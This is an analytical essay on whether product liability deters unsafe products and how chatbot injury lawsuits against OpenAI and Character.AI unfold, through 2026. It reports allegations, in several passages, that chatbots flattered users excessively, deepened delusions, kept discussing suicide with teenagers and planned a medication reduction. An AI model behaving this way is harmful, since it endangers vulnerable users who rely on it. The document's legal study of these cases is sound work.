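In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky answered that this evidence is much too weak to justify condemning a body of law. Polinsky and Shavell replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010) that their critics had misrepresented their own position, which was that product liability is often unwarranted, not that it should be abolished for all widely sold products. They are right about that, but the milder claim depends on the same studies.

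Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging objection is that none of the studies measures how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. American courts had long held careless manufacturers liable, and the studies measure only the effect of adding liability for defective products in the 1960s and 1970s. Polinsky and Shavell find it implausible that the older negligence law had a large effect and the new law none. If negligence law had made companies take precautions, they argue, the stricter law should have made them take more, and accidents should have fallen.

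The care model does not support this answer. In that model, a well-judged negligence standard already produces as much care as strict liability, so the switch could leave planes and cars as safe as before, however much the old rule had improved safety. Polinsky and Shavell are thinking of precautions that courts could not observe or appreciate under negligence. But a court deciding whether a design is defective must also ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, so it will often overlook the same precautions, as they concede in their first article.

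Part of their answer still holds. The rules changed, but lawsuits also became far more frequent and expensive, and the care model predicts that manufacturers take more care when more victims receive compensation. If manufacturers had been badly under-deterred in 1976, a ninefold rise in the cost of claims should have reduced accidents enough to show in the data.

Goldberg and Zipursky also object that planes and vaccines are unusual products. A plane has to avoid crashing to work at all, and biology and regulation limit how a manufacturer can redesign a vaccine. Polinsky and Shavell reasonably reply that a manufacturer can still add backup systems to a plane or make it harder to stall. But they accept that regulation and customer pressure may be stronger in the three industries than for the average widely sold product, that liability may therefore improve safety more elsewhere, and that it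 would add more to safety if there were no regulation. This matters for a lightly regulated field like AI, because the null results come from industries in which a regulator and wary buyers had already done much to make products safer.

Each side quotes selectively from Graham's study of cars. Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise that liability contributed to most of the improvements he examined, but omit that he did not find any effect on deaths, and Polinsky and Shavell are right to complain about this. Still, Graham could not have detected a small effect in national road deaths, most of which have nothing to do with defective cars. Polinsky and Shavell also undervalue improvements that liability merely hastened. If lawsuits bring forward a remedy that the market would eventually have forced, they save people who would have died in the meantime. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of defective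 Firestone tyres, which probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

Their other positive evidence is weaker. They cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large firms, to show that product liability influences design more than regulation or reputation does. Schwartz had noticed that the body of that study does not support its summary. Only one of the nine companies interviewed seems to have made its designs significantly safer because of product liability.

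Goldberg and Zipursky are more persuasive on how pressure from lawsuits, customers and regulators interacts. A lawsuit can uncover facts that journalists and regulators then act on, so customers and regulators might do less if the lawsuits stopped. The Character.AI case looks like an example. Polinsky and Shavell had already mentioned this effect, but they doubt that it matters much for widely sold products, because problems with those tend to come out anyway. Goldberg and Zipursky say little about legal costs, which remain the sceptics' strongest argument. Product liability's expense is well established, but the exchange leaves its benefit uncertain.

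### Deterrence that is real but imprecise

Schwartz had already proposed reading such mixed evidence by separating a strong claim about tort law from a moderate one. The strong claim is that tort law deters as thoroughly as economic models imply, while the moderate claim is that it deters a significant amount but considerably less than that. He rejects the strong claim because those models imply that almost nobody would be negligent, yet negligence remains common after a century of lawsuits. A study of 31,000 hospital records from New York in 1984 found that about one patient in a hundred was injured through negligence. Some manufacturers were negligent too. The drug company Eli Lilly promoted an arthritis drug in the early 1980s although it knew of deaths overseas, and 50 Americans died before it withdrew the drug.

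Schwartz accepts the moderate claim, partly because of evidence from inside organisations. In a 1987 survey of 232 large corporations, about 32% reported that product liability had led them to improve the safety of a design, and about 22% that it had led them to change a manufacturing or operating procedure. Polinsky and Shavell distrust such surveys, since companies may exaggerate and nobody checks their answers against accidents. Schwartz's interviews are more convincing because they show how a legal cost reaches someone who can act on it. One supermarket chain charged the cost of customers' falls to the store where they happened, which lowered the store's profit and therefore its manager's annual bonus. The chain's risk manager told Schwartz that management usually approved his proposals for safety spending once he could show that they would have prevented a recent claim. Management had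 often rejected similar proposals when he could promise only better customer relations.

Schwartz wrote before most of the medical research was done, and he relied on an estimate that malpractice liability had reduced negligent injuries in New York by about 30%. That estimate now looks too optimistic. His general position has held up better, since driving studies published after his review found a moderate effect.

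If he is right, much of the argument over the ideal liability rule concerns differences too small for companies to notice. He advises economists to spend less effort on rules that would achieve perfect deterrence and to accept cruder ones that put a significant part of the loss on whoever can prevent it. For AI, the choice between strict liability and negligence would then matter less than whether developers are liable at all and whether the cost reaches the team that decides on a release. The advice is less useful when the rules differ greatly. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree over who should pay for harms that careful developers still cause, and if those harms are large, companies would notice the difference.

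### Effects on new technology

Liability can also lead companies to invent safer products to avoid claims, or to give up on new ones because they cannot predict how courts will treat them. Moore and Viscusi compared firms' spending on research with their liability costs as a share of sales. According to Viscusi's summary in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), research spending rises with liability costs while those costs are low or moderate, and falls when they become very high. He warns that cause and effect are difficult to separate. Industries with rapid technical change also had higher liability costs, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike novel risks. Another possibility is that new products are more dangerous until their makers understand them.

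Viscusi also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared non-vehicle accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000 in states that did and did not limit liability. They estimated that these limits prevented about 24,000 deaths. They argue that liability raises the price of protective products such as safety equipment, so people buy less of them. The vaccine episode shows that this can happen. But the death rates include many accidents unrelated to defective products, so the estimate of deaths prevented deserves less confidence than the explanation.

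When liability keeps a product off the market, that doesn't prove the public was harmed either. Schwartz describes how Monsanto, a chemical company, abandoned a substitute for asbestos because it feared lawsuits. Monsanto thought the product was excellent, but the Environmental Protection Agency had identified it as a possible carcinogen, so nobody can say with confidence whether the public lost or gained.

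*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, shows how suppliers' liability risk can reduce innovation among their customers. Around 1990, after a maker of defective jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the raw materials. Other suppliers of such materials then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. The paper found that patenting in medical implants fell steeply compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers showed no significant change. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

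An AI developer that sells access to its model is in a similar position to DuPont, and its deployers are in a similar position to the implant makers. If a small medical start-up cannot pay for the harm its chatbot does, the injured patient has good reason to sue the developer, which might then stop serving medical start-ups. But DuPont lost little by leaving the implant market because implants were a negligible part of its business, whereas an AI developer may depend on deployers for much of its revenue. The developer is therefore more likely to drop the riskiest uses than to abandon deployers in general.

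### Which AI harms resemble the successful cases

Liability has had the clearest effects where accidents are frequent, their causes are plain, and premiums or budgets rise with claims. Workplace injuries meet all these conditions and car crashes meet most of them. Most medical errors do not, although forgotten surgical instruments have an obvious cause. The pattern is partly due to measurement, because economists need many accidents to detect a change in the rate. Liability might also prevent some rare disasters without leaving evidence. But the pattern also has a practical reason, because a company that sees the same claim every month can learn what causes it and what it costs.

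The table applies these conditions to several kinds of AI harm. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Frequent? | Cause plain? | Who pays as harms increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | yes, once fleets are large | usually, from the car's own records | the operator or its insurer |
| Costly errors in customer service or office work | yes | often | usually the deployer |
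| Suicide or self-harm after long chatbot conversations | rare for any one user | disputed, even with complete records | the developer, through a few large lawsuits |
| Fraud or hacking with a model's help | yes | seldom traceable to a particular model | mostly the victims |

Self-driving cars come closest to the conditions in which liability has worked. A company that runs a fleet can count its crashes, compare them with those of human drivers, and see its costs fall after it corrects a fault. AI errors in office work are also frequent, but the deployer usually bears the cost first. The deployer can press the developer for a better model or buy from a competitor, so the cost to the developer is mainly lost business.

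Chatbot injury cases look more like medical malpractice cases. Courts have little experience judging whether a chatbot's design is reasonable, and a suicide usually has several causes, so a developer may know that it could be liable without knowing which change would protect it. Doctors seem to have responded best when the law gave them specific duties, so liability would probably work better for chatbots if the law did the same for developers, for example by requiring them to alert a parent when a child talks of suicide.

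Even very frequent fraud and hacking may lead to hardly any claims against developers, especially when the criminal used downloaded weights. An AI catastrophe would be even less like workplace and road accidents, because insurers have no history of claims they could use to set a premium, and developers have no series of smaller payments that would help them see which precaution is missing.

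## How long AI injury lawsuits take

Employers and insurers learned from a steady run of similar claims. Chatbot developers have had only a few dozen injury suits to learn from, so it matters a good deal how soon each one affects release decisions.

Most American injury suits follow the same course. The plaintiff files a complaint and the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it. If the judge lets any claims proceed, the two sides go through discovery and then settle or go to trial, and the loser of a trial can appeal. The table gives the dates of these stages for the leading AI cases and for two older disputes that juries have decided. It is current to early December 2026, as far as public reports show.

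| Case | Harm | Suit | Ruling that let claims proceed | Outcome so far | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Feb 2024 | Oct 2024 | May 2025 | agreement to settle, Jan 2026 | limits on sexual content, Oct 2024; no open-ended chat for minors, Nov 2025 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | none reported | pending, in a group of 33 suits | parental controls, Sept 2025 |
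| Adams estate v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Aug 2025 | Dec 2025 | none reported | pending, in the same group | none clearly linked |
| Florida State University shooting suits | Apr 2025 | by May 2026 | none reported | OpenAI has asked for dismissal | none clearly linked |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting suits | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | none reported | none reported | wider criteria for alerting police, Feb 2026 |
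| Florida v. OpenAI | various | June 2026 | none reported | none reported | none clearly linked |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | various | 14 Oct 2026 | none reported | none reported | none clearly linked |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Apr 2019 | 2021 | June 2025 | $243 million verdict, Aug 2025, which Tesla contests | recall, Dec 2023 |
| Social media addiction cases | over many years | from early 2022 | autumn 2023 | first verdicts, Mar 2026; Meta settlement, Aug 2026 | Instagram accounts for teenagers, Sept 2024 |

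### From the harm to the lawsuit

Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, and most later plaintiffs have been quicker. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in early August 2025, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). The law firm behind both cases, Edelson PC, also sued Google in March 2026 over a death the previous October. In April 2026 it filed seven more suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, less than three months earlier (Edelson PC, 2026).

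Experience probably explains some of the improvement. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring Garcia's case, also represented the Raines, so it did not have to work out again which legal claims might fit a chatbot. Lawyers also have a financial reason to look for such cases early. Edelson PC, for example, advertises for clients harmed by chatbots and charges them nothing unless it wins.

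Tracing the harm takes much of the remaining time. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone. It was harder for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the police investigated his devices but left the family without information for three months, and his father then had to find American lawyers. The family sued in October.

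Tracing an injury to an AI system is harder still for third parties, who have no access to the user's account. A gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, and a victim's family had filed a federal complaint against OpenAI by the time National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) appeared 13 months later. The Tumbler Ridge families sued much sooner, but they had the unusual advantage of knowing that OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months before the shooting.

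These intervals include only people who have already sued, so the true average delay from harm to filing is longer than the four to eight months in the best-known cases. Nobody can calculate that average yet, because California generally allows two years for a wrongful-death claim, and some families who lost someone in 2025 or 2026 may not sue until 2027 or 2028.

### From the lawsuit to a ruling

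Garcia's case took 23 months from the death to the agreement to settle: eight months to the filing, seven more to the judge's ruling and another eight to the settlement. That is fast for American litigation over a new technology. But the parties settled before the court reached the merits, and the case produced little law. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) presented the central question as closed, but a year later lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, still described it as open.

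The Raines' case is already slower. Fifteen months after they sued, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed their son a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. The main reason is that many other people have also sued. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked California's courts to put their cases and the Raines' before a single judge, a procedure called coordination. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants, product and legal questions, and that separate judges might contradict one another.

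In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases, now known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raines and the Adams estate had opposed it. Murphy suspended all 12 cases until the courts assigned a coordination judge, which halted OpenAI's challenges to the complaints. The lawyers had to keep discussing their existing disputes over documents but could not ask a court to settle them.

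The new judge, Ethan Schulman, held a hearing on 24 July to plan the litigation. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by then, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In early August, nearly a year after the Raines had sued, Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side. He warned that he expected them to cooperate "without undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

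On 1 December 2026 the group had 33 lawsuits, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal explains that OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. There seems to be no trial date yet.

Coordinating the cases adds months before the first ruling, which further delays any feedback. It also strengthens deterrence, because more depends on that ruling. If Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI will face that ruling in 33 cases at once, which should worry it more than losing a single early motion to the Raines.

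Other courts may rule first. The estate of Soelberg, the son who killed Suzanne Adams and himself, sued OpenAI separately in federal court in December 2025. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause that case while the state case went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026). In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the university shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

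State governments have sued OpenAI in nine more courts. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that they too mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Because so many judges are considering similar questions, the first ruling should come sooner than a ruling in the average case, but the second may conflict with it.

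The states' suits can involve less delay than the families' because an attorney general can ask a court to stop a practice without waiting for an injured person to come forward and prove what caused the injury. Iowa has brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and that claim did not require a death.

Private plaintiffs can also get before a judge within days if they ask for an emergency order. A woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner stalk her sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) asked for a temporary restraining order and accelerated discovery, with a hearing on 13 April. This route suits an ongoing danger from an identified user. It would help little with a fault in a model's general behaviour, because a judge would first need evidence of what the fault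 is and how to fix it.

### Two disputes that reached juries

In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The case against Tesla reached federal court in 2021 and went to trial in July 2025. On 1 August 2025, six years and three months after the crash, the jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict and said it would appeal.

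Tesla knew before the verdict that inattentive drivers were a problem. The federal road safety regulator had opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021, and in December 2023, 20 months before the verdict, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software's checks on drivers' attention. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure for a recall.

The social media cases are closer to the chatbot ones, since they also concern psychological harm to young people and the design of an app. Families began suing Meta and other companies in early 2022, and judges let part of the litigation proceed in the autumn of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that the first verdicts against the companies came in March 2026, in New Mexico and California, and that the federal litigation alone includes thousands of claims. Many states sued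 Meta in October 2023, and Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss their case and sent it to trial in August 2026. Meta settled that month.

The social media cases took about four years from the first filings to the first verdicts. The delay is longer for families whose children were harmed well before 2022. Other plaintiffs are still waiting, because courts first try a few representative cases, called bellwethers, to show both sides what the rest may be worth. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes the parties preparing for another round of bellwether trials in California.

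The care model gives a rough estimate of how much these delays weaken deterrence. At the illustrative 15% discount rate used earlier, a payment 23 months after the harm, as in Garcia's case, costs a company about 23% less than an immediate one. A payment after six years and three months, as in the Tesla case, costs about 58% less. A company that expects to settle within two years therefore keeps most of its incentive to be careful. If the chatbot cases instead take as long as the social media cases, the delay will weaken their deterrent effect considerably more.

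The slow cases at least spare later plaintiffs from starting again. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue social media companies, used the same design-defect theory against Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025. Bernard and Hendrix see a similar pattern in the October suits, where many accusations resemble those the states had just resolved with Meta. Some of the courts' years of work on social media may therefore carry over to chatbot cases.

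### Changes before any ruling

Like Character Technologies, OpenAI acted before a court ruled. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a blog post on the day the Raines sued about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Five weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, limit the hours of use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

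OpenAI made these changes while denying responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it argued that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A company can thus improve a product without admitting a fault in it, and a safety signal can lead to changes long before anyone agrees on the facts.

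A fast response can still be inadequate. Parental controls help only families who set them up, and the teenager has to agree to link accounts. Florida's complaint, filed eight months after the controls launched, still alleges that ChatGPT collects minors' data "with no parental oversight". Mathias Habib's father told reporters that the family had never worried about the technology, so they would have had little reason to look for controls. Mathias died almost eight months after the Raines sued. If his father's allegations are right, ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with the 15-year-old in the spring of 2026 without ending the conversation.

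### Press, politicians and the companies' own plans

The lawsuits probably don't deserve all the credit for these safeguards. A company that announces a safeguard on the day a lawsuit is filed must already have been working on it, or at least planning it. The filing most plausibly determined when the company announced the safeguard, and perhaps how soon the company finished it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promised that the company would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence that lawsuits don't drive its safety work, because a defendant has good reason not to describe improvements as responses to a lawsuit. But OpenAI had acted without a lawsuit before. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, users complained about an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it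 within days.

OpenAI faced other pressures in the same weeks. The New York Times published a long article on Adam Raine's death on the day of the filing. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of chatbots on children. A Senate subcommittee heard from Garcia and the Raines five days later. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month, so the lawsuit or any of these other pressures could have prompted them.

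The timing of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors suggests that political pressure influenced it more than Garcia's lawsuit did. Nothing decisive happened in her case in October 2025, five months after the judge's ruling and three months before the settlement. But on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors altogether, and the company announced its ban the next day. It had probably made the decision earlier, since a company is unlikely to give up part of its audience on a day's notice, but it may well have expected such a bill. New lawsuits in September had also added to its legal risk.

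Tumbler Ridge is the clearest case of a company making a change without being sued first. After the shooting in February 2026, the press revealed that OpenAI had known about the attacker's account, and Canadian ministers summoned the company. By the end of the month, OpenAI told the government that it had widened its criteria for alerting the police. Altman also apologised publicly before the families sued in late April. OpenAI was presumably aware that it might be sued, but the lawsuits themselves cannot have caused these earlier steps.

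The lawsuits still mattered because they gave reporters and senators much of their material. The evidence supports only the claim that a filing, together with the attention it attracts, can lead to a change within weeks, and that such attention can have a similar effect without a lawsuit.

### Delay counted in models

ChatGPT changes so often that model releases are a better measure of delay than months. The coordinated suits arise from GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. In the week after his death, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later that year, and GPT-5.3 early in 2026. Florida's complaint dates GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and GPT-5.5 to April.

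That makes seven models in about a year, or one every seven or eight weeks, leaving out smaller and specialised versions. OpenAI released two of them before the Raines sued, four before Judge Murphy coordinated the cases, and all seven before the plaintiffs had an approved team of lawyers. It has released more since, and the total by the time of a verdict could easily be several times higher.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model less than three weeks before the Raines filed their complaint. After users protested, the company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days and kept it available to them until it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A ruling in the first six months of the case could therefore have affected a model that people were still using in ChatGPT, but the jury trial will now come after the model's removal.

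A late verdict can still correct a company's way of working, though it helps much less with a fault peculiar to one model. In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs complain of ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree with users, and insufficient testing before release. Some of these are features of the app or habits of the company, which can persist when the model changes. Mathias Habib's last conversations with ChatGPT took place after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app, so if his father is right, the trouble continued without that model.

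The number of users also grows during the delay. According to the same petition, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, more than 200 million above OpenAI's figure for March. Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit, four and a half months apart, both fall within or close to that period. Even in that time, which is short for a court case, the number of people exposed grew by some 40%.

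The length of a lawsuit can also be compared with how fast AI capabilities grow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely about software. They were around an hour in March 2025, shortly before Adam Raine died, and METR now finds horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the doubling continued at that pace through a three-year lawsuit, horizons would double ten times, growing about 1,000-fold. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach nearly 14 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even if it ended much sooner, models would be far more capable when a court ruled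 than when the case began.

Time horizons are largely irrelevant to the existing suits, because they don't measure danger. A model does not become worse at talking to an unhappy teenager because it can write more software unaided. The comparison matters for claims like Iowa's, about agents that act on their own. The length of task an agent can manage strongly affects what it could do wrong, and a court that ruled in 2029 on an agent from 2026 would be assessing a very different product from those then on sale.

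### What a filing can do without a verdict

So far, only the filing of a lawsuit has reached AI developers quickly enough to affect their next few releases. The suits were filed eight months after Setzer's death and four months after Raine's, and each company announced changes the day it was sued. The ruling in Garcia's case over Setzer's death came 15 months after he died, and the product did not visibly change for another five months. OpenAI has had no comparable ruling.

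Discovery might one day be quicker than a ruling, since it can reveal internal documents before a case is decided. But in the largest group of cases, the February 2026 suspension temporarily prevented plaintiffs from enforcing discovery.

Filing a lawsuit puts pressure on the defendant mainly because it may eventually have to pay, so the slow later stages matter even if the defendant learns nothing from them. The social media verdicts of March 2026 presumably made every pending chatbot suit more alarming to OpenAI. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would make such suits less alarming, and OpenAI might then respond to the next complaint with little more than a blog post.

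A developer can see warning signs well before a lawsuit is even filed. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and that the company's leadership overruled safety staff who wanted to tell the police. OpenAI accepts that it did not alert the police. If the rest of the families' account is right, OpenAI's leaders had the information ten months before any lawsuit was filed, early enough to act on it before the shooting.

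## How well lawsuits tell unsafe products from safe ones

A developer that responds within days of a filing may still be responding to the wrong thing. Some suits are against companies that took proper care (false positives), and some unsafe conduct never leads to a suit (false negatives).

### How much one lawsuit reveals

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much these errors matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of AI releases are unsafe, and that people sue over 30% of the unsafe releases and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 releases, that gives:

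| | Sued | Not sued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 releases that draw a suit, 30 are unsafe, so a suit raises the probability that a release is unsafe from 10% to 25%. An unsafe release is three times as likely to draw a suit as a safe one, but safe releases are nine times as common, so three-quarters of the suits concern safe releases. Of the 880 releases that draw no suit, 70 are unsafe. The absence of a suit therefore lowers the probability only to about 8%, and a developer that isn't sued learns very little from it.

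Noise also weakens deterrence. If each suit costs the developer $10 million, an unsafe release costs it $3 million on average and a safe one $1 million. Only the $2 million difference rewards safety, and the other $1 million is in effect a tax on releasing anything. If a is the chance of having to pay damages D after an unsafe release and b is the chance after a safe one, the reward for safety is

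(a − b)·D

Doubling the damages would double this reward but also double the tax. If b were as high as a, no amount of damages would give the developer a reason to be careful.

Strict liability is meant to make a company pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care, so a suit against a careful company can be justified. Such a suit is still misleading as evidence that the company was careless.

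### The record in medicine

Nobody has measured a and b for AI releases. The best measurements come from medical malpractice, where doctors can review patients' records and judge whether the care was negligent. Doctors did this in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, using the New York hospital records behind Schwartz's figure of one negligent injury per hundred patients. From that sample, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated 27,179 negligent injuries among the state's 2.67 million hospital patients in 1984.

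Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records with malpractice claims from across the state. Eight of the 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a claim, or 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state. Most of the claims they found came from patients in whom the reviewers could identify no negligent injury.

If 1.53% of the 27,179 negligent injuries led to claims, about 416 of New York's 3,570 claims, or 12%, were well founded. By Bayes' rule, a claim therefore raised the probability of a negligent injury from 1% to 12%, while the absence of a claim left it at 1%. The 12% is rough because it depends on eight patients, and the study's margin of error allows anything from zero to about a quarter.

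Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, disagreed with most readers, who took such results as proof that malpractice suits cannot deter negligence. They compare claims to a screening test for a rare disease, in which most positive results come from healthy people because there are so many of them. In data from two large studies, a patient with a negligent injury was on average more than 20 times as likely to file a claim as a patient without one, so claims are linked to negligence. But a single hospital can hardly see this link in its own claims. Based on the New York figures, a hospital that halved its negligent injuries would see its claims fall by only about 5%. If that meant 19 claims a year instead of 20, its managers could not tell the improvement from luck.

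Courts and insurers seem to do better with the claims that reach them. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. They judged that 63% involved an injury due to medical error. Patients received money in 73% of those cases, but in only 28% of cases with an injury but no error. Overall, 73% of outcomes matched the merits. Wrong outcomes favoured doctors more often than patients, with 16% of all claims involving an error but no payment and about 10% involving a payment but no error. The reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have inflated the match rate, although they were told to ignore it.

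Part of the gap between the 63% and the 12% from New York comes from definitions, since Studdert and colleagues counted any medical error, including errors that a court would not call negligent. The New York estimate also rests on only 51 claims. The studies disagree about outcomes too. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, reports that the Harvard researchers found no relation between negligence and how a claim ended. Studdert and colleagues' much larger sample is probably the better guide to outcomes, but it leaves out everyone who never claimed, so the evidence that most negligent injuries go unclaimed comes from New York. Combining the two studies gives a very rough estimate that one in 90 negligently injured patients collects any compensation. In the care model, q would then be about 0.01, far below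 the 0.2 in the earlier example.

Achieving even this accuracy is slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and lawyers, experts and other overheads cost another 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

Studdert and colleagues found little sign that lawyers were deliberately pursuing weak cases. More likely, patients and their lawyers had trouble finding out, before they sued, what had happened. People who sue over a chatbot have an advantage over surgical patients, who were asleep during their operations, because the chatbot user's phone or account often holds the whole conversation.

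### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A transcript doesn't show whether a user would have died by suicide or become delusional without the chatbot, since both also happen to people who never use one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of an app's 10 million users would die by suicide in a year anyway, and that the app raises the number to 1,050. The probability that the app caused any particular death is then about 5%, so under the more-likely-than-not test, no family should win on the statistics alone, despite the 50 extra deaths. The same uncertainty could also lead a jury to blame the app for deaths it didn't cause, because many of the other 1,000 people may have confided in the chatbot too and left transcripts that the jury finds damning.

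Families who sue try to rule out other causes of the harm. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, sued OpenAI in November 2025. Their complaint described a successful student from a loving family who had a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT immediately before his death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Ruling out other causes is harder for a plaintiff who was already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A jury could easily attribute all of that to the disorder. If chatbots are most dangerous to people who are already unwell, the users they harm most will often have the hardest time proving that a chatbot was responsible.

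In some claims, the path from the chatbot's output to the harm is more direct. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese citizen with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A neurologist can testify with some confidence about the effects of reducing such a drug, far more than any expert could have about the effect of a conversation on a despairing person.

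Another problem is that negligence law often does not allow claims for purely emotional or economic losses. Ramakrishnan would extend it to such losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Developers would then have to pay for more of the harms their models cause, but juries would also have to decide more cases in which the cause of the harm is unclear.

### Harms that never reach a court

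Victims sometimes do not know that AI was involved. Judge Conway summarised an example from the complaint in her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). When Sewell Setzer became withdrawn, his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know that he was using Character.AI and blamed social media. If the complaint is right, a professional looking for the cause of a boy's distress missed the app. A family with a less visible injury, or with no reason to search a phone, would probably miss it too.

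Other harms are too small for any one person to sue over. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states alleged in their October complaints that ChatGPT gives poor tax advice and weakens people's critical thinking, along with more serious harms. Someone who overpays $300 in tax will not hire a lawyer. A state can sue on behalf of everybody, and a class action can combine many small claims. In the same week as the states' complaints, a mother and her two children filed a class action that seeks to combine claims over OpenAI's use of children's data. Neither kind of suit helps much unless somebody can estimate the total harm.

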